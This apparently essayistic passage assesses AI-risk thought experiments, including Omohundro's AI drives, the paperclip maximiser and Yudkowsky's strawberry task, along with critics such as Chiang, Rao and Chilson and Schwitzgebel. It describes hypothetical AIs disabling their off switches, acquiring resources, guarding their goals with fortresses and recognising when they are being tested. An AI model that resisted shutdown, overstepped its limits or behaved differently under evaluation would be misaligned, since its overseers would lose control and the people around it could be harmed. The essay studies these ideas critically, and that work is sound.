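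The comparison with Feynman is weaker in two respects. First, he relied on laws that physicists had tested, whereas Muehlhauser and Hibbard rely on a definition of an agent, and they acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI. Second, somebody had a reason to produce tiny writing once it was possible, but nobody wants a machine that replaces its users. If people build one, they will probably do so by accident. Exploratory engineering gives designers good reason to look for such faults early, but they can't use it to estimate how often the accident will happen.

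### Omohundro's paper as a forecast

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed Omohundro's paper on AI drives as one of five famous forecasts, looking for unstated assumptions. They were not hostile reviewers, since Armstrong had defended the orthogonality thesis a year earlier and they thanked the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) for its support.

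They divided the forecast into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an ordinary AI design *could* end up protecting itself, gathering resources and so on. They judged this "nearly certainly true", because every step makes Omohundro's chess machine better at chess and is therefore consistent with its programming. The strong claim, that such a machine very probably *would* develop the drives, they found to need several more assumptions.

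Armstrong and colleagues tested the strong claim partly by looking at people. If an AI could have any motive that a human can have, as Armstrong and Bostrom argue, humans should have Omohundro's drives too, but many don't. Financial traders may come closest to being maximisers, but only at work. Plenty of people reject powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro therefore has to assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from many humans, or that those humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this might be true but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

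They also questioned whether an AI would choose to become a maximiser. Omohundro thought it would, to stop wasting resources on inconsistent choices. But a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An AI might value accurate weather forecasts and also something about its users that it can't yet describe precisely. If it turned itself into a maximiser of accuracy, it might permanently lose the other value. An AI that knew it didn't fully understand itself could reasonably stay inconsistent and accept small losses, as people do when they buy extended warranties. A group of AIs might also agree to remain less than perfectly rational so they could get along.

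The remaining assumptions are about how similar AIs would be and how strong their drives would be. General claims about AIs with utility functions work best if the AIs' goals are simple, and Armstrong and colleagues thought it fairly reasonable to assume that most of these goals would be simpler than human morality. Whether an AI would sacrifice anything else to its goal matters even more. An AI that wants more resources is a danger only if it gets them dangerously, for example by sacrificing human lives, and they called the assumption that it would do so "plausible but unproven".

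Armstrong and colleagues still found Omohundro's paper useful. Economists draw supply and demand curves for imaginary, simplified people and can then explain why a real market behaves differently. Designers could use the chess robot the same way, by explaining how their system differs from it and whether the difference makes it safer. The designers of the robot in the off-switch game, for instance, could point to its uncertainty about what people want. This is probably the best use of Omohundro's example, because it doesn't depend on his forecast being right.

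Armstrong and colleagues also thought that critics' failure to dismiss warnings about AI gave those warnings some support. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the people giving the warnings had found a flaw. This suggests that safe design is harder than those critics thought. But these exchanges are weak evidence about how real machines will behave, partly because the people who found the flaws were defending their own warnings.

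### From possible to probable

These thought experiments can show that a mind is possible without showing that anyone will build it. In his essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Chiang (2017) says that one could imagine superintelligence taking "almost any form with equal justification". It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems too abstract for humans to understand.

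One reply is to count the possibilities. In the podcast that MIRI transcribed, Sam Harris said that more of the possible superintelligent AIs would be unsafe than safe, so the unsafe kind would be easier to build. But counting gives a probability only if people choose more or less at random. A thief who guesses once at a four-digit lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, while the owner can open it every time because he knows the combination.

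Yudkowsky's reply in the same conversation was better because it was about engineers. He said that people who knew enough could build almost any kind of mind, even an otherwise faultless one that thought 51 was a prime number (it is 3 × 17). He worried that a safe version might take two years longer to build than a careless one, and that the careless one would be able to do huge harm before the safe one was ready. He expected current training methods to produce unintended goals, as evolution did when it selected humans for spreading their genes.

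This reply depends on claims about training and competition, which evidence can support or refute. The example of evolution suggests that a system's goals can differ from whatever its training selected for. But humans have many goals and aren't maximisers, so the example doesn't suggest that training would produce an agent that cares about only one thing. Evolution is also a single case, and developers can inspect and correct a system in ways that natural selection could not.

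How much danger remains depends heavily on which goals training usually produces. Suppose developers test every system before release, and the tests pass every system with acceptable goals but also 1 in 100 of those with dangerous goals. If half of trained systems have acceptable goals, about 99 per cent of those that pass will have them too. If only 1 in 10,000 has acceptable goals, the figure falls to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and imagining a dangerous system in more detail would not reveal the real ones. Studies of language models can help, because they show which motives training on human text tends to produce. They also give a reason to doubt the tests, since some models recognise when someone is testing them.

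### Whether intelligence has a top end

The phrase "maximally powerful intelligence" implies that intelligence has a scale with a maximum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it has no such scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

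Suppose a theorem-prover scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for running a kitchen, while an all-rounder scores 5 for both. If the tasks count equally, the theorem-prover leads with an average of 5.5. If the kitchen counts double, the theorem-prover's average falls to 4.3 and the all-rounder leads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the usual picture of AI progress to climbing a mountain, and say that this mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

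They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others. An image-recognition program might identify objects reliably in a wide range of conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will pass through a human-like stage on its way to superintelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar weakness, because its scores depend on the choice of programming language. But most of the thought experiments don't require a maximum level of intelligence. A machine that scored 9 for mathematics and 6 for kitchen work would beat the all-rounder whatever weight each task was given. Armstrong and colleagues respond similarly to Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. They point out that even if he is right, an algorithm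 could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever encounter.

A machine could be dangerous without being better at everything. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in the Middle Ages. They might understand how wet towels cool a room, but they wouldn't recognise the design as a solution, because it uses laws of nature they don't know. An AI that understood some part of the world much better than we do could surprise us in the same way, even if it were very bad at ordinary tasks such as cooking.

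Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks great general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

Their objection does weaken one reason for using extreme examples, which was to rule out stupidity as the cause of harm. If abilities are uneven, a system like Yudkowsky's traffic controller might know everything about human bodies and still misunderstand something else that matters. The objection also weakens any argument that a machine so clever would *surely* think of something, such as the arguments that it would find a way around its off switch or realise that paperclips are pointless.

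### A human type in disguise

Pinker, LeCun and Zador accused the inventors of these stories of projecting human ambition onto machines. Chiang makes the more specific accusation that the machine is really a company. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is picking strawberries, which destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. He says this machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up would like to do. Later, in Scientific American, the historian Jill Lepore applied the same reading to Bostrom's paperclips.

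According to Chiang, the machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's plan is a good idea. Companies lack it too, because markets don't reward their leaders for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has imagined a devil in its own image. He thinks the fear is sincere but reveals more about technologists than about machines.

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that a resemblance is not evidence against a risk. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody infers that fusion power is impossible. Alexander regards companies and AIs as two kinds of non-human optimiser, so he would expect them to be alike in some ways. People who work at Facebook know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He adds that the worry about AI didn't start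 in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was in Oxford and, he thinks, Yudkowsky was in Chicago.

Alexander is right that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. His reply shows that Chiang's argument fails, but not that any machine would behave like the strawberry picker. Chiang also applies a human standard when he writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberry fields isn't in its own best interests. If the AI wants only strawberries, it has no other interests for the fields to harm.

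The comparison with companies is still useful because companies are real agents whose goals can differ from those of the people inside them. Few companies do everything that would raise their profits, because laws, competitors and their employees' consciences restrain them. The paperclip story leaves out these restraints, and a reader can ask how much each would limit a real machine.

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, rejects the fears more completely. He defines hyperanthropomorphism as giving machines "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, such as intention, self-awareness and general intelligence, without a clear idea of what those traits are. He thinks these traits make sense only for a being that has experiences, one that there is "something it is like" to be, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Rao allows that a computer might have experiences at about the level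 of a salamander, more plausibly if it had a body and a place in the world. GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, had neither. He thinks a superintelligent GPT-3 makes as much sense as a superintelligent shade of blue, a joke he borrows from Douglas Adams.

He also warns against inferring general intelligence from one measurable skill. If looking 30 moves ahead made a program more intelligent than one that looks two moves ahead, then a printed bus timetable, which "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, would be more intelligent than either. This is a good point, and it is consistent with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's.

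But the thought experiments don't depend on machines having experiences. The Outcome Pump has none, and the coffee robot disables its off switch only because 0.99 is more than 0.80. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention, to keep a room at a set temperature. He would need to explain why pursuing a target through long plans requires experience when pursuing one through short steps doesn't. He says he doubts optimisation theory in general, but he defers that argument.

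Rao seems to accept that an AI with a robot body might one day invent technology and revise its plans when they fail. A commenter on his essay asks whether he thinks that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it would never want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. Rao also expected models trained on internet text to have too incoherent a picture of the world to behave impressively as agents. Such models have since repaired real software over many steps, without anyone first having to settle whether they experience anything.

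### Questions to ask of any example

The five cases and the objections to them suggest four questions for judging any story of this kind:

1. **Which limit has the writer removed?** AIXI has no limit on thought, and the Outcome Pump has almost none on what it can bring about. A conclusion about one kind of power may not apply to the other.
2. **Where does the goal come from?** Bostrom doesn't explain how his programmers ended up with a paperclip machine, Hutter makes the reward an input, and in the squiggle story the goal comes from training. A goal becomes likely only with a believable account of its origin.
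3. **Has a human motive slipped in?** One test is to change the facts so that the motive and the goal recommend different actions. The coffee robot passes, because it would switch itself off if that made the coffee more likely to arrive. Readers can also slip in a motive of their own, as when they expect a machine to see that its goal is silly.
4. **What changes when the limit returns?** On a weak setting, the Outcome Pump usually leaves the mother where she was. Cohen's agent leaves its reward alone while it is too weak to take control. Both look safer than they would be with more power.

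### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky proposed a task that tests these questions well. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and do nothing else. He told Harris he chose it because it is clearly physically possible but so difficult that the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. It also doesn't seem to raise any deep moral questions. He thinks getting an AI to do it without destroying the universe is 90 per cent, if not 99 per cent, of the work of making AI safe.

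He removes the limit on biotechnology, but the disasters he fears require other abilities. He says the AI might find it convenient to build further superintelligences, stop people from shutting it down, and put giant fortresses around the strawberries. He assumes an AI able to invent the biotechnology could also do these things. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, such an AI might know everything about plant cells but be bad at building fortresses.

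The main difficulty in Yudkowsky's strawberry example is how the AI gets its goal. Bostrom's machine already wants paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky asks whether developers could make an AI want the strawberries and nothing more. He believes present methods would fail. Pope objected that human text would give a machine no examples of this goal to learn from.

An AI could build a fortress around two strawberries without the jealousy that might lead a human owner to build one. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that both strawberries are on the plate, and a fortress would raise this to 99.99 per cent. A maximiser with no other concerns would build the fortress, but an AI that stopped as soon as it was 99 per cent sure would have no reason to. The example therefore assumes that the AI is a maximiser, but not that it has a hidden human motive.

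If the AI takes the instruction to do nothing else as a preference for a world in which nothing else changes, it has a reason to stop the neighbours from painting their fence, but if it takes the instruction as a rule about its own conduct, it can leave them alone. Even then, somebody has to decide which side effects are acceptable, because growing strawberries uses water, power and air. Those decisions require some of the human judgement that the task was supposed to avoid. Critics have pointed out that a kind AI might also fail the task, since nearly two people die every second and an AI that cared about them might not be willing to stand idle just after inventing powerful biotechnology.

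If the limit is fully restored, the AI can't make the strawberries, and nobody finds out whether it would have stopped. An AI that could make them but couldn't protect them might put them on the plate and stop only because it could do nothing more. To an engineer, it would look the same as an AI that had learned to leave things alone. She could test for the difference by giving the AI a way to make success slightly more certain, such as control of the laboratory's locks, and seeing whether the AI used it. Researchers can already try this with easier tasks, though a system that recognised the test might leave the locks alone for that reason.
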